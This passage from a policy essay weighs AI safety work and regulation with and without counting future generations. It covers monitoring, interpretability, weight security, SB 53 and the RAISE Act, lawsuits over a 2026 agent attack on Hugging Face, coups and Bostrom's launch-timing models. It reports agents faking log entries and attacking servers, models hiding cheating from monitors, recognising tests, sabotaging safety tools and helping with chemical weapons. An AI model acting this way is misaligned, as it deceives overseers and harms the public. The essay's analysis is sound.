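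Interpretability could provide a check that doesn't depend on a model's output. In a small example using the open model Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, although the margins of error overlap. This suggests that the model represents approval of a teammate's cheat partly as permission, but the finding doesn't make any customer safer yet. The case for interpretability rests mainly on systems that may arrive in the coming years. A donor concerned with people alive today might therefore fund it but rank it below monitoring, which already stops particular attacks.

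### Weights, misuse and ordinary software

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, so a theft gives away an asset that was expensive to build and exposes the public to whatever the thief does with it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it strengthened its protection against theft and added safeguards to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It took these measures as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. Present harm is enough to justify keeping out criminals, but keeping out a determined foreign intelligence service costs much more, and the case for funding the last improvements might depend on the far future.

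Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using separate filters to catch what gets through, but they are incomplete. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that, in some tests, two of its models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

Shulman and Thornley give $16 trillion as the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. At that figure, a biological safeguard that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 1 in 160,000. Nobody has shown that AI safeguards achieve this, but the required reduction is small. A donor who counts 10^16 future lives would concentrate on pathogens that might kill everyone, while a health ministry would also want protection from one that might kill 100,000 people.

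Hardening software means finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. Some of the year's incidents depended on such flaws. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents that attacked Hugging Face uploaded malicious datasets to gain deeper access, then ran commands on its servers. In one of the milder cases Anthropic reported, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on another organisation's server.

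Website owners and their users have reason to want such flaws fixed sooner, because human criminals can exploit them too. Someone who leaves out the far future may well rank this work higher. A longtermist would care most about the software that protects AI laboratories and other critical systems, while an ordinary official would start with the most widely used software.

### Technical work with a weaker present-day case

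Some alignment research does not address any present failure. Researchers working on the theory of ideal agents, for example, use mathematics to study how a perfect reasoner would make decisions, handle questions it does not have time to work out, or keep its goals while redesigning itself. They hope a better understanding of reasoning will help people build advanced AI safely. The work protects people only if the theory is ready in time and applies to the systems companies build.

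Suppose such a programme costs $100 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a theory that removes a tenth of a 5% extinction risk. In expectation, it lowers the risk by 1 in 2 million. If the benefit came immediately, the programme would easily pass the American cost-benefit test, which at this cost requires a reduction of 1 in 40 million. If the benefit came after forty years, discounting at 7% would raise the requirement to about 1 in 2.6 million, and the programme would barely pass.

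Even without the delay, a donor who counts only people alive now would pay $25,000 for each life saved, five times the cost at GiveWell's charities. After a forty-year delay, roughly half of the people alive now would have died anyway and the rest would have fewer years left to lose, so each year of life saved would cost about four times as much. A donor who counts 10^16 future lives would save five billion of them in expectation and would hardly care about the delay.

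The 1 in 10,000 figure is made up, and it determines the result. If the chance of success were 1 in 100 and the benefit came soon, the same programme would save living people for $250 each. Someone that optimistic could justify it without counting the far future. But anyone who thinks success is unlikely or a long way off needs the far future to justify this research's rank and budget, and possibly to justify doing it at all.

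The case for very costly assurance against risks that experts already consider tiny is also weak. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Suppose such a risk amounted to a 1 in 10 million chance of everyone dying. At the current value of a statistical life, the US government should pay up to about $470 million to remove it. A donor who counts only people alive now should pay about $4 million, and one who counts 10^16 future lives should pay $5 trillion. On a rights-based view, each person can complain of losing only about two minutes of life expectancy, so it is hard to see how anyone could demand more than inexpensive precautions.

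Someone still has to assess the risk to learn that it is small. Assessments also go out of date. Bowman and colleagues studied the models deployed in the summer of 2025, a year before Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer's project.

### Whether today's fixes will work on later systems

Without the far future, the case for large AI safety budgets rests mostly on a possible catastrophe in the next few decades, so work on today's agents needs to help with much more capable ones. There is reason to doubt that it will. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* argues that systematic testing can find and fix many failures to follow instructions or stay within limits, but acknowledges that such testing does not deal with a model that strategically works out how to defeat the tests.

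Järviniemi and colleagues studied how these failures change from one model to the next. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, most of them several times, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
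| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop after Mythos 5 came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so much more often. OpenAI's rates rose with each model, but they are also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it held back mostly because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

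An attempt to fix a problem can also hide it. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who rewarded models during training for reasoning that a monitor did not flag as cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

Work on the causes of bad behaviour is more likely to carry over to later models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, such as deciding that a real person is only simulated. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported finishing the task, but their evidence about training is indirect. If they are right and developers keep training models the same way, later models will have the same fault and more ability to act on it, so learning to correct it now would be useful preparation.

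IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper that linked reward hacking to worse behaviour. A model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to. That would make early work on cheating more valuable than the harm from bad code alone suggests. Vaid's results are less clear. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if they had not. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

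Security measures are more likely to carry over to later systems because they do not require a model to cooperate. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small faked entries. Keeping logs where agents cannot alter them will make sense for any later system. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

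Observed failures also help researchers study the ones they fear. Anthropic argues that once researchers have an example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers can measure similar behaviour and design safeguards against it. The company also reports substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models resorted to blackmail. But this kind of learning may not last. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra cautions that the attack might be the last major warning people get.

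So the objection is strong against patches that only stop a model from failing a known test, and weaker against work on causes, containment and investigation. This difference also matters to people alive now, because in the expert panel's rapid scenario there is a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, when most of today's children will still be alive. Someone who ignores the far future should therefore still pay extra for work that is likely to carry over, up to the value of the harm it could prevent within the lifetimes of people alive today.

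## Which governance work holds up without the far future?

A developer can monitor its agents or secure its model weights on its own. Governance deals with developers that don't take such precautions. Most of it costs the government little, but it also burdens companies, their customers and people waiting for delayed products, so a rule that is cheap for the government can still fail a cost-benefit test.

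All seven instruments in the table protect people alive now. They differ in how strict they can become before the cost outweighs that protection.

| Instrument | Ordinary interest or right | Main cost | Where the ordinary case runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports | Knowing the risks one faces | Staff time, exposed secrets | Reports on trivial faults |
| Whistleblower protection | Freedom to warn the public | Leaks and false alarms | Publishing dangerous technical details |
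| Liability | Compensation for victims | Insurance, fewer products | Huge damages for disasters that didn't happen |
| Mandatory testing and licences | Protection from unsafe products | Delay | Delays of weeks or months |
| Chip export controls | National security | Lost sales, losses abroad | Controls on ordinary computing |
| International agreements | Safety from other countries' systems | Inspections, restraint | Limits that nobody can verify |
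| Safeguards against seizing power | Political freedom | Slower decisions | Obstruction of lawful governments |

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets safety rules for the companies that train the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

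Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets no minimum number of deaths for systemic risk. The term covers risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because the models could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, and an incident that causes even one death counts as serious.

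None of these definitions mentions future generations. Lawmakers can include them, as in the 1992 UN climate convention, under which countries should protect the climate for "present and future generations". One recital of the AI Act mentions AI's long-term impacts on individuals, society and democracy, but only in a summary of voluntary ethics guidelines. The American threshold of 50 deaths is one hundred-millionth of the 5 billion that Shulman and Thornley use for a global catastrophe. Some supporters of these laws may have had the far future in mind, but the laws' duties apply to disasters much smaller than extinction.

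### Reports and warnings

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

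The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If it doesn't, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it under this law. Someone who cares only about the present has reason to want a lower threshold, because small incidents happen often enough for developers and customers to learn from them what goes wrong.

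Reporting is fairly cheap. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that a typical high-risk application, which costs about €170,000 to build, would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the rules, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures do not cover frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems), which need far more work but also cost far more to develop. If five frontier developers each spent $20 million a year on disclosure, preventing one incident every seven years that would have killed 50 Americans would repay the combined $100 million a year.

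The best objection to these laws is that they may achieve too little. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to California Legislature records. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whistleblower protection helps enforce the reporting rules, since outsiders rarely know what a company has left out. Current and former OpenAI employees warned in a 2024 open letter that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, as quoted in a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier bill. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection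 covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An employee could still disclose something dangerous or raise a false alarm, but reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, which limits the damage.

### Two lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs tried in November 2026 to enforce safety duties through older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models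 it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A company spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

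The complaint argues that people who use computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is close to Hansson's right against risk, since Hugging Face and its users gained nothing from OpenAI's test. The complaint also quotes OpenAI employees' warning of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but its main claims don't depend on that warning.

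The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost much more. The Florida Attorney General's Office made similar claims in a complaint filed in June 2026, where it also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and asks the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

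Four nonprofits sued five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit) on 12 November. They want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on that date, and from letting AI systems run research into more capable ones (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). The suit alleges unfair competition through danger to public health and interference with the use of property, including computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

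Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by listing harms that have already happened, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then cites company leaders' warnings, including about "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". Those are deaths of people alive now, so even this part of the argument does not depend on the far future.

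The proposed freeze would stop five companies from building anything more capable, which goes far beyond what the past harms justify. A false police report, for example, is a reason to contain agents better. The case for a freeze has to rest on the chance of a catastrophe, which a judge would have to assess before one happens. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about such suits. No court had ruled when the nonprofits filed, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted that no defendant had yet responded.

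### Paying for disasters that did not happen

Liability usually applies after a victim proves harm. The company then pays, and the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to be careful. This fails for the largest disasters because no company could pay for the damage. The nonprofits' complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

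In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would account for the risk of harms too large to compensate. Developers would then pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe left them unable to.

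Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 1 million chance of killing every American. At $14.2 million a life, the expected loss from that chance is $4.7 billion, or 470 times the actual damage. A large developer might be able to pay that, but Weil's idea would probably need new legislation to work at this scale, because the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the court also counted 10^16 future lives at the same price, the bill would be about $140 quadrillion, more than a thousand years of world output. Liability can therefore make a company account for the people it endangers now, but not for the far future, because no company could pay those damages.

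### Testing, licences and delay

Mandatory testing requires a developer to check a model for dangers, or let outsiders do so. Licensing goes further by making the developer wait for approval. American law has moved away from both. A draft of SB 53 in California Assembly records would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law only requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors. New York's original act banned the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced that text. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for outside checks, but according to EconoTimes it sets no mandatory timeline or sanction.

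Testing costs little compared with waiting. If progress in AI adds 1% to American output each year, a licensing system that keeps the country permanently one year behind would make output about $280 billion a year lower than it would otherwise be. A three-month lag would lower it by about $70 billion a year.

The expert panel's forecasts give a rough limit on how much delay is worth accepting. In the panel's rapid scenario, the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is 1% by 2030, or about 0.25% a year. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of Americans, a licensing system that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth about $117 billion a year, which justifies a delay of five months. In the slow scenario, the risk is about 0.02% a year, and the same system justifies a delay of 12 days.

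Rapid progress would probably also make delay more expensive. If AI added 5% to output each year instead of 1%, the five months would shrink to one. An official who leaves out the far future can therefore defend a wait of several weeks if the danger is near and the licence reduces it substantially. Justifying a system that routinely holds models back for a year or more would take a higher risk, a much more effective licence or another moral premise, such as Hansson's right against risk.

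The assumption that a licence removes a tenth of the risk may also be wrong. Regulators would rely on tests that some models can detect, so an approval might be weak evidence that a model is safe. A slow approval process would also hurt large companies less than their smaller rivals. These objections are reasons to prefer short, narrow reviews of models with known dangerous abilities, and to let regulators withdraw approval when something goes wrong.

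### Chips and treaties

Export controls limit the supply of hardware. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. Officials usually defend the controls as a way to slow China's military and surveillance programmes, a national security argument that does not depend on the far future.

American export controls on technology for China have large costs. Crosignani and colleagues (2024), in the New York Fed study *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, estimated that they reduced the stock market value of affected US suppliers by $130 billion. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter of 2025 after the government restricted exports of one of its chips. American cost-benefit analysis also leaves out foreigners who lose access to useful technology, so a donor who counts everyone equally should rate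 the policy lower than an American official would.

The main objection to the controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make them useless. The controls reduce the risk of an AI accident only if the leading developers use the extra time for safety work. If those developers race ahead instead, the controls may just change which country has the accident. Extending the controls to ordinary computers would affect far more harmless users and is hard to defend on present interests alone.

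International agreements could limit that race. Each country bears part of the risk from every other country's systems, so it may accept limits on its own developers if others do the same. An agreement can also bring in governments that value the lives left out by a test that counts only Americans.

A country that cheats on such a treaty gains an advantage over those that comply. Inspectors could look for very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but they could not easily see what software runs inside. Governments have good present-day reasons to share incident reports, agree on tests, and accept stricter limits if they can verify compliance. Giving up a military advantage on trust is harder to justify to the citizens who would be exposed if a rival cheated.

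### Using AI to seize power

Someone who wants to take over a country needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, and many coups fail because too few of them cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse.

One danger is open loyalty to a single person. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow his orders, even unlawful ones. Another danger is secret loyalty, where a company executive, or an engineer with enough access, trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. If the armed forces then adopted the model, he could control their weapons without holding any office. Models that help build their successors might also pass the loyalty on, so it could outlast the people who put it there.

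Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access to advanced AI. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals. A few people could then use the equivalent of a huge expert workforce for planning, propaganda, hacking and weapons design before others had anything comparable to defend themselves with.

To address these dangers, they propose that developers train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, have auditors look for hidden loyalties, and keep any one person from changing or using the most powerful systems alone. Governments would require military AI to obey the law, buy it from more than one developer, and give legislatures and courts enough access to check the executive.

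The case for these safeguards is strong on a democratic or rights-based view. People have a claim to take part in choosing their rulers, and a dictator wrongs them even if he kills nobody and the economy grows. Cost-benefit analysis handles this less well because officials have no standard dollar value for political freedom. Suppose losing it were as bad for each American as losing a tenth of the value of their remaining life. Safeguards that cost $1 billion would then pass a cost-benefit test if they lowered the chance of a successful seizure of power by 1 in 470,000. To prefer them to malaria charities, a donor would need them to lower that chance by about 0.6 percentage points, or by 1 in 4,000 if the regime would rule the whole world. The donor might well support these safeguards as policy but give money elsewhere.

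American AI safety law barely covers this danger. An AI-assisted coup would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk if nobody died or was seriously injured and little property was damaged. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a president who gained control in steps that were each legal. The AI Act's definition fits the problem better because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

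The hardest part is deciding which uses of power are legitimate. A model that refuses an unlawful order to arrest opposition leaders protects democracy, but one that refuses a lawful order during a real emergency puts its developer's judgement above that of elected officials. Sharing powerful systems among more institutions also creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse them. Audits, access records and rules that require two people to approve sensitive changes raise both problems to a lesser degree, and they are among the cheapest measures. Licences and secret national AI projects can make matters worse, since they may leave very few people or institutions in control of the most capable systems.

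### Losing influence without a coup

Humans might also lose control without anyone trying to take it, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if humans repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

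The argument holds even if every AI system obeys. A company automates its work because its competitors do, and a government gives AI systems more decisions because they are faster and cheaper. Each change may be sensible on its own, but together they weaken people's bargaining power. The effects also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their profits to lobby against rules that would protect workers' influence, and AI-produced media can make those changes seem normal. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may have too little power to do it.

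Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, the government might depend instead on revenue from a few companies that own the AI. It might then have less need to please its citizens, as in some states that depend on oil.

One can reasonably reply that people would still own the companies and could still vote, and that voters could tax AI profits and share them out. AI advisers might even help ordinary people understand politics and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues respond that people can keep their formal rights while those rights lose their effect. They may be right, but their argument is a forecast of how whole societies will change, and there is much less evidence for it than for the agent failures of 2026.

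Present interests justify tracking how much influence people keep over important decisions, preserving human judgement in courts and elections, and planning for tax revenue that does not come from wages. Strict limits on automation are harder to justify. A rule that reduced American output by 1% would cost $280 billion a year. If losing political influence were again as bad as losing a tenth of one's remaining life, the rule would have to lower the chance of that loss by about 0.06 percentage points for each year it was in force to justify that cost. If the loss came thirty years later, discounting at 7% would raise the requirement to about 0.45 percentage points. The rule might also preserve jobs without protecting people's political influence.

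Neither the American laws nor the lawsuits help much with disempowerment, which would come from thousands of ordinary business decisions. SB 53 requires a single incident, and it would be hard to say whom to sue.

A seizure of power or a gradual loss of influence could be permanent, which is a separate reason to prevent either one, as with Greaves and MacAskill's AI dictatorship. Someone who counts only people alive now and their grandchildren has little reason to distinguish a regime that lasts a hundred years from one that lasts a million. They should put most of their effort into preventing the more likely abuses and making it possible to undo them within a lifetime, through elections, independent courts and emergency powers that expire. If they also counted the far future, they would put more effort into preventing the few abuses that might never end, even if others were much more likely.

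## When do the two kinds of reasoning point in opposite directions?

For most AI safety work, leaving out the far future changes how much to do or what to do first. But it can reverse the answer to how soon we should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task). About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures in time to save many people now alive. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this is a strong reason to hurry only for someone who leaves out future people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how long existing people should be willing to wait.

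### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for roughly another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

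(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient who refuses the surgery will die anyway.

The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be one in three. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the highest worthwhile risk would be two in three.

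### How long to wait

Few people think the only options are now and never. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's next model weighs these against each other. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and r the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

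r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how fast the risk of a fatal launch is falling. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small term for the life people enjoy while they wait. Solving for p shows that people should launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

For example, if the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, another year of research lowers it by about two percentage points. The chance of missing out on a successful launch is also about 2%, so the best wait is only eight months. The table applies Bostrom's formula to other cases.

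| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest waits make sense in between, when the risk starts high and falls steadily but not quickly. If the risk is extreme and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

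Bostrom then discounts future years of life, which makes the distant centuries count for less, so people should take more care to survive the near future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, people should launch at once. But with the same discount rate and the risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that, waiting is better because it improves the odds of getting that life. A dislike of gambling with one's life lengthens the waits somewhat.

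The simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40 a year overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At that rate, 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%, because most people who will die in the next 40 years won't die soon. With the real death rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years.

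### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in every area, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

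On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, it is better to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing than to set a fixed date.

This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. The tests in Bostrom's model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and real tests may be worse, since some current AI models can recognise when they are being tested. If the burst never comes, rushing through the earlier stage will have given up time for no benefit.

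### Higher incomes or longer lives

Bostrom's argument for speed depends on people living much longer. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) shows how much less risk people should accept if AI mainly makes them richer. In the simplest model from the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use.

Using AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes a year of life worth roughly 6 years of consumption. Growth divided by risk is 10, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

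When people should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Under log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With stronger aversion to risk, they should stop after two to five years, at a total risk of 2% to 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk would be 5, and they should stop immediately even under log utility.

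In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) finds that people would accept a one-time risk of dying from AI of up to 33% under log utility, but 2% or less if they are more risk-averse. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious group would accept about 25%, because another healthy decade adds much more to a rich person's life than a fourth television. Jones says people would then care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

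People will disagree about such gambles even if they agree on the odds. Jones warns in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poorer countries might also accept more risk because they have more to gain from growth. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to benefit from an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier date.

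### Counting everyone who might live

The number of future people cancels out of Jones's basic calculation. Extinction would deprive each of them of a life, and growth would benefit each of them, so a larger population multiplies the loss and the benefit equally. The size of the future favours delay once the calculation includes the possibility of having the benefits later.

A person who waits 40 years for superintelligence may well die before it arrives, though humanity will probably survive. On what Bostrom calls the impersonal view, which counts all possible future people, the main drawback of waiting is therefore the chance that something else destroys humanity first. That is why Bostrom could argue in 2003 that a small cut in existential risk justifies a delay of millions of years.

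The waiting model can show how far apart the two views are. Ord's estimates of existential risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 3% a century, or 0.03% a year. If successful superintelligence would end those dangers, the 0.03% can replace the human death rate in the model. With an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then about 40 years, by which time the AI risk has dropped to 0.3%. The next table shows how other changes affect this case.

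| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple waiting model | 8 months |
| Discount future years at 3% | 2.6 years |
| Discount at 3%, and life after launch is twice as good | None |
| Use the real death rate | About 10 years |
| Success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | 11 years |
| Give up 10% of life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |
| Maximise humanity's chance of survival | About 40 years |

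The second-last row comes from a reader who reran the model in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the original case, life expectancy after the best wait is about 1,120 years. If people gave up a tenth of that, they could wait 11 years and reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Rejecting a rush therefore takes some willingness to make sacrifices for later generations, but not strong longtermism. Most of the sacrifice, though, would fall on people who died during the wait.

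The size of the disagreement also depends on how fast safety research moves. If it cut the risk by only 1% a year, launching at once would be best under Bostrom's simple model, while maximising humanity's chance of survival would mean waiting about 190 years. If it cut the risk by 90% a year, the wait would be 1.3 years under the model and 3 years to maximise the chance of survival. Faster safety research therefore brings the two views closer together, and it is valuable on both.

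### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom's models average the gains over everyone, but a launch would endanger people who might get nothing from it. One reader imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would get the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. But if one person in ten benefited, a launch would still raise the average at any risk up to 77%, although the other nine would face the same danger without benefiting.

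Another reader pointed out that the now-or-never model gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone as to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These replies are reasonable, but they mean a gain in average life expectancy cannot justify a launch by itself. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about the consent of the people at risk.

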